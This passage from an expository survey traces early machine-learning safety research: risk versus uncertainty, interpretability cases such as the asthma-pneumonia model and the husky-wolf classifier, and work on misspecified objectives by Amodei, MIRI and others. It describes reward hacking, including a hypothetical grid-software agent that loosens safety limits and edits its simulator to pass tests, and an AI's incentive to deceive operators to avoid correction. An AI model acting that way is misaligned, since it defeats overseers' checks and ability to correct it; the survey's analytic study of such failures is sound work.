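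Risk is the expected loss from an outcome whose probability is known. If a drug injures one patient in a hundred, and we count each injury as a loss of 50, the risk is $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$ per patient. Epistemic uncertainty arises when some or all of the probabilities are unknown because people lack information that they could in principle collect. If no pregnant woman has ever taken the drug, a doctor can infer very little about a pregnant patient's chance of injury from the one-in-a-hundred figure.

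Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledged that some decision theorists would assign probabilities even under uncertainty, but they kept risk and uncertainty separate. The distinction matters for machine learning because training automatically lowers risk by minimizing an average loss, but does not address uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim's incompleteness is a further problem, since a designer could know every probability and still leave out a goal.

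### Why a low average loss is not enough

An unsafe model can have a low average loss for several reasons, including distribution shift. For example, surgical robots often learn from well-trained surgeons doing elementary stitching exercises, which may not represent real operations. Statisticians can correct for some shifts, but Varshney and Alemzadeh pointed out that these corrections don't help when nobody can find out which distribution the training examples came from.

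Even examples from the right distribution can leave large gaps. Where training data are sparse or absent, the model's output depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the kind of model and the way it learns. Suppose all of a restaurant's past deliveries were within 5 kilometers and took about 10 minutes plus 4 minutes per kilometer. A linear model and a decision tree could fit these records about equally well but make very different predictions for an order 20 kilometers away. The linear model will extend the line and predict 90 minutes. The decision tree, which sorts orders into groups and predicts each group's average, will put the new order with the farthest ones in the records and predict about 30 minutes.

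A low expected loss also gives little assurance to someone who will use the model only a few times. Suppose a model makes a disastrous error, with a loss of 1,000, on one patient in a thousand and no other errors. Its expected loss is 1 per patient. A clinic that uses it on ten patients has about a 99% chance of no loss, since $0.999^{10} \approx 0.99$, and about a 1% chance of an average loss of at least 100 per patient.

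In his first paper, Varshney used these points to divide applications into two types. In Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, errors do serious harm, the model makes few predictions, and the training data may not be representative. In Type B applications, such as choosing the top story for a web portal, errors do little harm and designers can test on millions of clicks. He thought minimizing average loss was enough only for Type B. He and Alemzadeh later dropped the labels but kept the distinction.

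### Four strategies from engineering

Möller and Hansson had sorted engineers' safety measures into four strategies, and Varshney and Alemzadeh looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, not using hydrogen in an airship removes the risk of the hydrogen catching fire. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommended using models that people can interpret and features that are causally related to the outcome.

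*Safety reserves* make a system stronger than its expected load requires. The counterpart is a model that does tolerably well under every condition the designer thinks possible. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown condition, $R(h, \theta)$ for the risk of model $h$ under it, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest risk any model could achieve. The designer then looks for the model that minimizes

$$\max_{\theta} \left( R(h, \theta) - R^*(\theta) \right)$$

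Suppose one model errs on 2% of cases in dry weather and 20% in rain, another errs on 5% and 8%, and the lowest possible error rates are 2% and 8%. At worst, the first model is 12 points above the lowest possible rate and the second only 3, so the designer should choose the second, although the first would do better on any test in dry weather. She can make this comparison only if she thinks to consider rain.

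Varshney and Alemzadeh treated fairness as another reserve. They suggested that the average harm to a protected group should be at most, say, 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. In a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, using applicants' surnames raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair, because surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste. Dropping the surname would not guarantee fairness, because other features may be correlated with it.

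*Safe fail* means that a system does no harm when it stops working, like an electrical fuse. A model can withhold low-confidence answers and pass those cases to a person. Designers usually measure confidence by how far a case lies from the boundary between two answers. In regions with no training data, the boundary's position depends only on the model's inductive bias, so Varshney and Alemzadeh recommended sending every rare combination of features to a person. When decisions take milliseconds, the most a system can do is stop in a reasonable way.

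*Procedural safeguards* include audits, training, posted warnings and, for machine learning, software that steers inexperienced users away from mistakes. Varshney and Alemzadeh also wanted organizations to publish their data, because inspecting the code alone does not show how a model will behave.

### Reading the rule that makes the prediction

Varshney and Alemzadeh argued for interpretability as a form of inherently safe design. Complex models such as deep neural networks may achieve high accuracy by exploiting biases in the training data, and then fail because the data change or because training led to "incorrect patterns or harmful rules." A person who can read a model may notice and exclude a feature that captures a quirk of the data. Ordinary training doesn't favor readable models, so the designer has to add a constraint or penalty, and the resulting model may score lower on the usual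 tests. Varshney and Alemzadeh accepted a possible drop in performance in exchange for less uncertainty.

Varshney's first paper didn't mention post-hoc explanations of complex models. In October 2016, Varshney and Alemzadeh wrote that such explanations do not assure inherent safety, but gave no reason. In the published version, they added that the interpretation "is not the decision rule that is actually used in making predictions." A post-hoc explanation resembles a hydrogen detector on an airship. It may give a useful warning, but it does not remove the hydrogen and may fail to detect a leak.

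Varshney (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, kept this position and added that interpretable models have a mathematical advantage. A designer can efficiently compute the maximum deviation of the outputs over a chosen set of inputs for decision trees, rule lists and some other interpretable models, but can get only looser bounds for an opaque model. The maximum deviation describes the worst case, which is not visible in an average loss.

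### Employees who were about to resign

Varshney and Alemzadeh's own example came from IBM. They had worked on a model to predict which employees would resign in the next six months, so that managers could offer them higher salaries or other reasons to stay. The model learned from personnel and pay records. Employees who had resigned were the positive examples and those still at the company were the negative ones, so some negative examples were people about to leave.

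A few of the best predictors of resignation concerned employees who had joined IBM through acquisitions and whose contracts had required them to stay for a fixed period. The pattern was real in the records, but Varshney and Alemzadeh did not expect it to continue. The team had insisted on a readable model and used C5.0, a program that builds decision trees and can turn them into if-then rules. Varshney and Alemzadeh credited this choice with revealing the pattern. The data also included an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, but nobody with a similar history. They had a person look at the file in such rare cases.

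This is only anecdotal evidence. Varshney and Alemzadeh did not report how many employees the data covered, how accurate the model was, or whether anyone would have found the pattern without reading the rules. It does show that a model can learn a bad rule even when its objective is correct. What the model relied on had to change, but its prediction target could stay the same.

### Asthma and pneumonia

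Varshney and Alemzadeh cited the pneumonia case, which Lipton also used, as an example of a harmful rule learned from data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traced the case to a mid-1990s research project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

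A less accurate program in the same project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors had usually sent asthmatic patients directly to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that lowered their risk. The researchers concluded that the neural networks had almost certainly learned the same rule. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other errors the networks might contain, so they chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix it by changing a single weight.

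Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained a model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the remaining 4,352. The model adds up a separate score for each of 46 features and for 10 pairs of features:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \cdots + f_{46}(x_{46}) + \text{scores for pairs}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f$ is a curve that a doctor can look at. A patient with a total score of −2.2 has a risk of about 10%. If having asthma contributed a further −0.5 (an invented figure), the patient's risk would fall to about 6%. If a doctor redrew the curve so that asthma contributed +0.5 instead, the risk would be about 15%.

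In the model, asthma did lower the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that the last two results had the same cause as the asthma result. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque models. The neural network of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression on these data by about 0.02, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy.

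The additional patterns support Varshney and Alemzadeh's objection to explanations that are separate from the model. In the 1990s, the readable rules served as a guide to what the neural network had probably learned. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana's team came to believe that the network had also learned the patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-writing program had not learned them. Removing the asthma rule would have left the network with at least two dangerous patterns.

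Whether the asthma rule is wrong depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. It needs repair before doctors use it to choose that care, because the data recorded deaths after treatment and the doctors needed to know who would die without it. This is a specification gap, since the label measured the wrong quantity before training began. Caruana (2017) said in another talk that it is not ethical to collect the correct data for asthma, which would mean withholding treatment from some patients. The doctor who redraws the curve therefore has to use medical judgment to decide how high it should go.

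### Huskies and wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) tested whether people could detect a wrong rule from post-hoc explanations. The paper's method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, records the original model's output for each, and fits a simple model that approximates the original on similar inputs. For a photograph, LIME can show which patches contributed most to the original model's output.

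Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with explanations of the predictions.

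| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have spotted the snow just by looking again. The researchers had planted a flaw that anyone would recognize on seeing it. To recognize the flaw in a pneumonia model from an equivalent explanation, a doctor would have had to know why asthma was a bad reason to send someone home.

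Another of their experiments shows that a test score can mislead. They trained a program to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a well-known collection in which authors' names and message headers reveal the answer. It classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of a new set of web pages on the same subjects, where guessing would have scored 50%. A version trained without many of the misleading features scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone comparing the two on held-out posts would have picked the worse program. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better one from explanations of a few predictions. Others improved the worse program by choosing words to delete, each spending less than four minutes per round.

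These results count against a strong reading of Varshney and Alemzadeh's objection, under which post-hoc explanations would be useless for safety. The explanations helped people find wrong rules, but they can't establish that no others remain. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any prediction, it identified more than 90% of those features on average. That is good enough to help someone understand a model, but the features LIME missed might include the dangerous one.

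### Whether a goal would predict anything more

In these cases, a wrong learned rule is a faulty association between certain inputs and outputs, such as snow and "wolf," that fails or misleads when people use the model. An acquired objective would steer behavior toward an outcome across new situations, including through actions that never occurred in training. The two can look identical while circumstances stay the same. If the usual response stops producing the outcome, a system with an objective changes its response, while a system that only follows a rule does not.

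The husky classifier has no objective in this sense. It receives one photograph and returns one label, and its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. We can already predict its mistakes from the rule "snow means wolf", so describing it as trying to find snow adds nothing.

The pneumonia model is a slightly harder case because its scores could decide who goes home, but it does not adjust them to keep asthmatic patients out of the hospital. If it gave an asthmatic patient a risk of 6% and the hospital admitted anyone above 10%, the patient would be sent home. If the hospital then lowered the threshold to 5%, a system that aimed to keep asthmatic patients out would have to reduce the score to below 5%. The model would still return 6%, and the hospital would admit the patient.

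Anyone can read the resignation model's whole list of rules, which determines every prediction it can make. If managers began to ignore its warnings about people from the acquired company, it would keep producing the same warnings. It would not start to flag those employees' colleagues, as a system might if it were trying to get the people from the acquired company a raise.

Describing the delivery robot by its goal is useful because knowing that it heads for lit porches predicts much of what it will do in new situations. Every trained system computes some function of its inputs, so in principle a rule could replace the goal, but nobody can read that rule off the robot's weights. In the other three cases, a short rule is enough to make such predictions.

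Varshney and Alemzadeh did discuss machines that act, describing surgical robots that learn by evaluating their own actions or by observing expert surgeons. They mentioned that the cost functions used to judge a robot's skill may be learned automatically instead of written by surgeons. The dangers they listed could all make a robot perform its task badly: failing instruments, noisy sensors, moving tissue, mistaken commands, and training data too narrow for real operations. They did not consider the possibility that a robot might learn to perform a different task well.

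## AI safety research of the same years: the designer writes the wrong objective

Interpretability researchers in 2016 mostly discussed models that only made predictions, so it is not very surprising that they overlooked wrongly acquired goals. AI safety researchers had more reason to consider such goals, because they wrote about robots and other agents that act over long periods, and some worried about machines far more capable than people. Yet two prominent research agendas from that year also traced most failures to the objective the designer writes down, and later researchers formalized this view in theorems.

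### Three kinds of accident

Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where in the process something went wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Sometimes the designer writes the wrong formal objective, so that maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data." A cleaning robot may knock over a vase because that lets it finish sooner and its reward doesn't depend on vases. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but she would also need penalties for damaged walls, shorted sockets, and so on. The robot may also hack its reward. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, and if it earns points for cleaning up, it can make new messes. If the designer notices that the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and rewards it for using bleach, it could pour bleach down the drain.

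In other cases the designer knows the correct objective, or could learn it by asking someone, but can't check it often. The cleaning robot should throw away candy wrappers and put aside stray cellphones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would help, but they don't want to answer such questions all day. For most of the training the designer has to rely on a signal that is easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can satisfy that by hiding the dirt under a rug.

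Finally, even if the objective is correct, harm may come from too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too simple to represent the right behavior. The robot may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways of mopping. If it learned its job in a factory, it may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap because it has never seen an animal.

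Amodei and colleagues thought wrong objectives had general causes that researchers could study, and did not only reflect the incompetence of individual designers. One cause they gave was that a robot can observe only part of the office it is supposed to clean.

### "Perfect beliefs"

The delivery robot that goes to lit porches had the right reward but badly chosen training runs, so it seems to belong with the accidents that happen under a correct objective. But Amodei and colleagues defined this class as accidents in which the designer would get the correct behavior "were the system to have perfect beliefs." The robot fits that definition only if its fault is a mistaken belief.

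The phrase makes sense in decision theory, which describes an agent by its beliefs and its objective. The agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to outcome $o$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the value its objective assigns to that outcome. If the designer has supplied the right $U$, a bad choice must come from a wrong $P$ or a failure to find the best action.

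A neural network trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to be built this way. The designer uses the reward to adjust the network's weights instead of installing $U$ in it, and the resulting rule for choosing actions may have no separate parts for beliefs and values.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot could correct all its false beliefs. She tells it that the customer lives at number 12, that the lit porch belongs to number 14, and that nobody at number 14 ordered dinner. If the robot was trying to reach the customer and used the light to find her, it will now go to number 12. But if it goes to lit porches regardless of who lives there, it will still go to number 14, whatever true beliefs it is given. Attributing this to a false belief about which deliveries earn a point assumes that the robot is after points, but it never had a training run in which going to the lit porch failed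 to earn one.

The causes that Amodei and colleagues listed describe the robot's training well, but the robot may not have the fault they expected those causes to produce. Their classification has no category for a wrong goal that comes from bad data, though they never argued that bad data can't produce one. When they discussed distribution shift at length, their examples were errors of perception and judgment, such as an agent that overloads a power grid because it confidently but wrongly perceives that a region is short of electricity.

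Some of the remedies they reviewed would help with a wrong goal anyway. One is importance weighting, which corrects for training examples that are unrepresentative. If $p_0(x)$ is the probability of a situation in training and $p^*(x)$ its probability in use, the designer multiplies the loss on that situation by

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Suppose the only lit porch belongs to the wrong house on 2% of real deliveries but on only 0.1% of training runs. Each of those runs then counts $0.02 / 0.001 = 20$ times, which makes going to the lit porch a much less successful policy. The owner can reweight the runs this way without deciding whether the robot has a false belief or a wrong goal. But in her actual training the lit porch was never the wrong house, so $p_0(x)$ is zero and there are no such runs to reweight. Amodei and colleagues warned that the method becomes unreliable when the training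 and real distributions are far apart.

### Transparency as a neighboring subject

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not include transparency among its five research problems, although Chris Olah, one of its two lead authors, is best known for studying what happens inside neural networks. Transparency appears near the end of the paper in a list of related subjects, with the question "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" Amodei and colleagues wrote that all the subjects on the list were urgent and promising and would probably overlap with their own.

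*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also mentioned "goal transparency" as part of an idea for preventing side effects, though the term sounds like a way to detect an acquired objective. An observer would watch the agent's actions and try to infer its reward function, and the agent would learn to act so that the observer could do this accurately. A robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room makes its purpose harder to guess, so the training would discourage such actions.

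The observer in this scheme sees only behavior, and from it she has to infer the reward that the designer chose. If she watched the delivery robot in the evening, she would conclude that it was taking meals to the people who had ordered them. The robot would pass because her conclusion would match the written reward exactly.

A footnote in the same paper comes closer to the idea of acquired objectives. It discusses hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent divides up a task and rewards other agents for completing the parts. Amodei and colleagues noted that these subordinate agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent might not serve its designer's. But the top-level agent sets the subordinates' rewards, so the likely fault is again a badly chosen reward, one level down.

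### MIRI's machine learning agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with very advanced AI, published its own machine learning agenda in 2016. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, the institute planned to spend about half its time on the agenda. The agenda was meant for a future in which advanced AI arrives relatively soon and develops fairly directly from existing machine learning.

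Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named two main obstacles: specifying the right objective function, and designing systems that avoid harm even when the objective function doesn't quite match the designers' intentions. In both cases, the danger comes from the objective the designer wrote. They defined a system that "has goals" as one that is optimizing some objective function, and did not distinguish the function that training optimizes from one that the trained system might pursue.

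Most of the eight research areas follow this pattern:

- *Environmental goals.* A designer wants a sandwich in the room but can only reward what the sensors report. The system might put a photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the scale.
- *Conservative concepts.* A system that is supposed to make screwdrivers might make extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap and still fit its concept of a screwdriver.
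- *Impact measures.* A system that is building a house for a homeless family should not tear down the neighbors' houses for materials.
- *Mild optimization.* If the task is to make 1,000 paperclips, the system should not use every resource it can get to make certain that it has counted them correctly.
- *Averting instrumental incentives.* A system may have reasons to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources, whatever its objective.

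Taylor and colleagues attributed the deception in the last item to the objective the system was given, not to secret goals of its own. If the programmers learn that this objective is flawed, they will want to change it, and a system pursuing a different objective is unlikely to achieve the current one. The system therefore has an incentive to hide the flaw.

The other three areas are closer to being exceptions. *Inductive ambiguity identification* concerns systems that detect when their training data don't settle a question. Taylor and colleagues retold a parable about a neural network that the US Army had supposedly trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the story, the training photographs showed all the Soviet tanks on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness.

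Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would keep both explanations of its data and ask for help when they disagreed. In the KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") framework, the learner retains every hypothesis that still fits and answers only when all of them agree. If the hypotheses are "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness," the learner stops and asks when it sees a bright picture of an American tank. Each reply eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with ten, one of which is right, needs to ask at most nine times. A delivery robot of this kind would have stopped in the street on the first night that the only lit porch was at the wrong address. But they acknowledged that efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantees depended on the right hypothesis being in the set.

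Taylor and colleagues considered this essentially the same technical problem as the distribution shift that Amodei and colleagues had discussed. But Amodei and colleagues classed it among the accidents that happen under a correct objective, whereas Taylor and colleagues treated it partly as a case of incomplete specification, because the training data don't suffice to specify the correct reward function. Neither group described the network as having acquired a goal, and the failure of a classifier of tank photographs can be explained without one.

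In the agenda's discussion of *robust human imitation*, Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was hard to see, even in principle, how anyone could be confident that "the goals an ML system is learning are in fact our true goals." The system might instead be learning similar goals that differ from ours in cases nobody has discovered yet. They were explaining why it is difficult to specify a process for value learning, in which a system infers what people want and adopts the result as its objective. Out of context, the passage is almost a definition of goal misgeneralization. But the designer of a value-learning system intends it to learn a goal and has to say how, so a wrong goal can still count as a flaw in her instructions. Taylor and colleagues responded by looking for an easier objective, doing what a trusted person would do after some thought, and asked how to write a function that would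 score the imitation.

Taylor and colleagues gave interpretability much more space than Amodei and colleagues had, in discussing *informed oversight*. They reviewed methods for visualizing neural networks, short lists of readable rules, and LIME, which exposed the husky classifier's reliance on snow. Such methods might let a person judge a system's "internal reasons for decisions" instead of the decisions alone. Taylor and colleagues doubted that methods that treat a system as a black box would work on highly capable ones, and noted that nobody had dealt with systems able to manipulate their supervisors.

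Their main example of why transparency is needed is a system trained to write novels by a person who rates its work. The system can copy a novel and disguise the copying, which is easier than detecting it. A reader who doesn't notice will rate the copy highly, and training will encourage more plagiarism. One proposal was to have the system produce a report with each novel, listing the works it had drawn on. The report would make the rating, which is also the reward, more accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations for a similar reason, to let a person see something that the score would otherwise have missed.

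### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, argued that designers can't avoid wrong objectives by taking more care. They compared a reward function with a contract between an employer (the "principal" in economics) and a worker (the "agent"). A complete contract would state the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts never come close, and economists have spent decades studying why.

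Several explanations for why contracts are incomplete carry over to AI. People can't think of everything that might happen, and working out terms for unlikely events takes more effort than it seems worth. Courts can't verify some things that matter to the parties, just as nobody knows how to make a machine recognize some things that matter to its designer. People may also leave a contract vague on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering." They counted fairness and bias in machine learning as alignment problems too, so their argument covers the lender and the employer in the interpretability papers as well as the cleaning robot.

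Economists have also found that it can be better to weaken the incentives for a task that is easy to measure. If a school paid its teachers only for test scores, they would have less reason to spend time on anything the tests didn't cover. By the same reasoning, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warned that a system may get worse at things nobody measures as its designers improve its performance on the things they do measure.

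Human contracts work fairly well despite their gaps. Suppose a company pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described this as an implied term, which law and custom add to the written contract. A fixed rule such as "never break a vase" can't replace the implied term, because what matters depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, people may not care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. They therefore proposed building systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action when choosing what to do.

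The comparison omits economists' usual assumption that the worker has interests of her own before she signs a contract. She may prefer to rest, and a good contract gives her a reason to work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's artificial agent begins with no interests except the reward function. They wrote that good algorithms produce behavior that performs well according to that function, and traced misalignment to the difference between the function and what people value.

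A trained robot may be more like the worker than this suggests. Pay influences the worker for as long as she has the job, but the owner of the delivery robot stopped giving it points when training ended. If it had picked up a preference for lit porches by then, even a complete reward function would no longer influence it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield touched on a related problem when they wrote that designers need to know a robot's current estimate of the reward function. They suggested that the robot's willingness to ask for help might reveal how good its estimate was. Like MIRI's value learner, the system they had in mind is trying to learn the right reward.

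### When an omission is certain to do harm

In a 2014 remark that Taylor and colleagues quoted, Stuart Russell explained why we should expect damage when a reward function leaves things out, although some omissions do little harm. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in the world, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values, and we may care about one of those. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this is bound to happen.

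In their model, the state of the world consists of $L$ attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The drug recommender that considered cholesterol but not whether patients took their pills had $J = 1$ and $L = 2$. The robot then improves the proxy as far as the resource limits allow.

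Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. With an invented starting point, and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero, the website develops like this:

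| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well at first, but total utility then falls below where it started while the proxy continues to rise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value.

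How bad that is depends on how low the missing attributes can go and how the person values them. The main theorem concerns the set of possible states worth at least $u$ to her. If this set is closed and bounded for every $u$, then maximizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push her utility below any given level, provided the missing attributes can fall far enough. If the set is not closed and bounded for some $u$, the robot can maximize some incomplete proxy without this happening.

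A simpler case with two attributes shows what the condition means. Let $a$ be revenue and $d$ diversity, with $a + d$ never above zero, and let the proxy include only $a$. The person's utility could be $a + d$, or it could be $-2^{-a} - 2^{-d}$, in which case each additional unit of revenue is worth half as much as the one before and each additional unit of lost diversity does twice as much harm as the one before.

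| $a$ | $d$ | Utility if it is $a + d$ | Utility if it is $-2^{-a} - 2^{-d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 0 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −8.1 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 | −1,024 |

With the simple sum, the robot can exchange diversity for revenue forever without making the person worse off. The set of states worth at least zero is unbounded, so the condition fails. With the other utility function, any state in which either attribute is below about −3.3 is worth less than −10. The set of acceptable states is therefore bounded, and the robot eventually moves outside it. The second utility function seems more realistic for most things people value, although the theorem also requires attributes that can become extremely bad.

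Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave the missing attributes exactly as they are, so that any improvement in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. This is difficult because the robot must preserve many things that nobody has listed for it. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy so that it includes whatever matters most to her at the time. For the website, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start, when they are scarce. Once all four attributes reach 5, she values a little more of each equally, and she should stop the robot or change its objective. Revising the proxy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and doesn't interfere with her revisions.

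The theorem is about a robot that maximizes whatever proxy it receives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remarked that researchers usually assume better optimization will produce more value, and that this assumption is "surely justified" if the objective is complete. That is true for the robot in their model, but it was not true for the delivery robot, which still took the dinner next door after it became very good at its job in the evenings.

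### How much a designer would have to specify

Researchers have continued to strengthen the case against written objectives. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They considered objectives that the designer fixes in advance and that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

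Marklund and colleagues defined catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function will rearrange the world in ways that serve no one's purposes, which is likely to be terrible. They called a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold between these two outcomes. The danger therefore comes from competence, since an incompetent agent stays close to the harmless case.

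Their more concrete example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could forbid both tricks once she knew of them, but Marklund and colleagues argued that she could never list all the others.

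Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy reward $\hat{r}$ must contain about the designer's true preferences $r^*$ if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \geq \frac{1}{p} \left( v \log_2 \frac{v}{q} + (1 - v) \log_2 \frac{1 - v}{1 - q} \right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $I(r^*; \hat{r})$ is the information in bits.
- $v$ is the threshold for catastrophe, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1.
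- $q$ is a number slightly above the value of maximizing an unrelated reward function.
- $p$ reflects how attainable outcomes are. For any particular outcome, one can ask how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and $p$ is the highest such probability.

The expression in parentheses grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so her objective has to rank a great many of them correctly.

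Suppose $v$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion. The expression in parentheses is then about 2.3, and the objective must contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A person who says which of two results she prefers supplies at most one bit, so supplying the objective this way would take billions of comparisons. Marklund and colleagues guessed that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

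The conclusion depends heavily on these guesses and on the theorem's assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about another, even if the two differ only by a single line in a log file. Marklund and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and proved a second version in which outcomes form groups of equal value. They argued that the required information could remain enormous, because a whole group might be as hard to attain as a single outcome. That seems doubtful for some groups. If a capable agent can nearly always bring about some outcome in which the power stays on and nobody gets hurt, and if all those outcomes are about equally good, then $p$ is close to 1 and the minimum in the example drops to two or three bits. The theorems alone therefore don't support their claim that the results apply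 to any objective produced by modern AI development.

They also proved that a less capable agent can be more useful. If the designer keeps the agent close enough to a harmless default, even a reward that contains very little information can produce a better result than the default. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they suggested that designers keep revising the objective while the system is in use.

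In all these results, the agent maximizes the reward it receives. Marklund and colleagues pointed out that developers often train a system, stop early, and deploy it with its weights frozen. Such a system no longer explicitly optimizes the reward, but some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were optimizing an objective. Marklund and colleagues left that possibility to future work. The delivery robot is such a system, and it seems to pursue an objective that its owner never wrote.

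## The rival view: training can give a system an objective of its own

Some AI safety researchers, many of them at MIRI or in contact with it, thought that a system could be dangerous even if its designer wrote a perfect formal objective. They argued that strong training may produce a system with goals of its own, and that training only ensures that those goals lead to good scores in the situations encountered during training. According to *Mesa-optimization*, a reference entry on LessWrong, where many of these researchers publish, even if the training process optimizes for exactly what the developers want, such a system "will not typically be trying to do the exact same thing."

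### The analogy with natural selection

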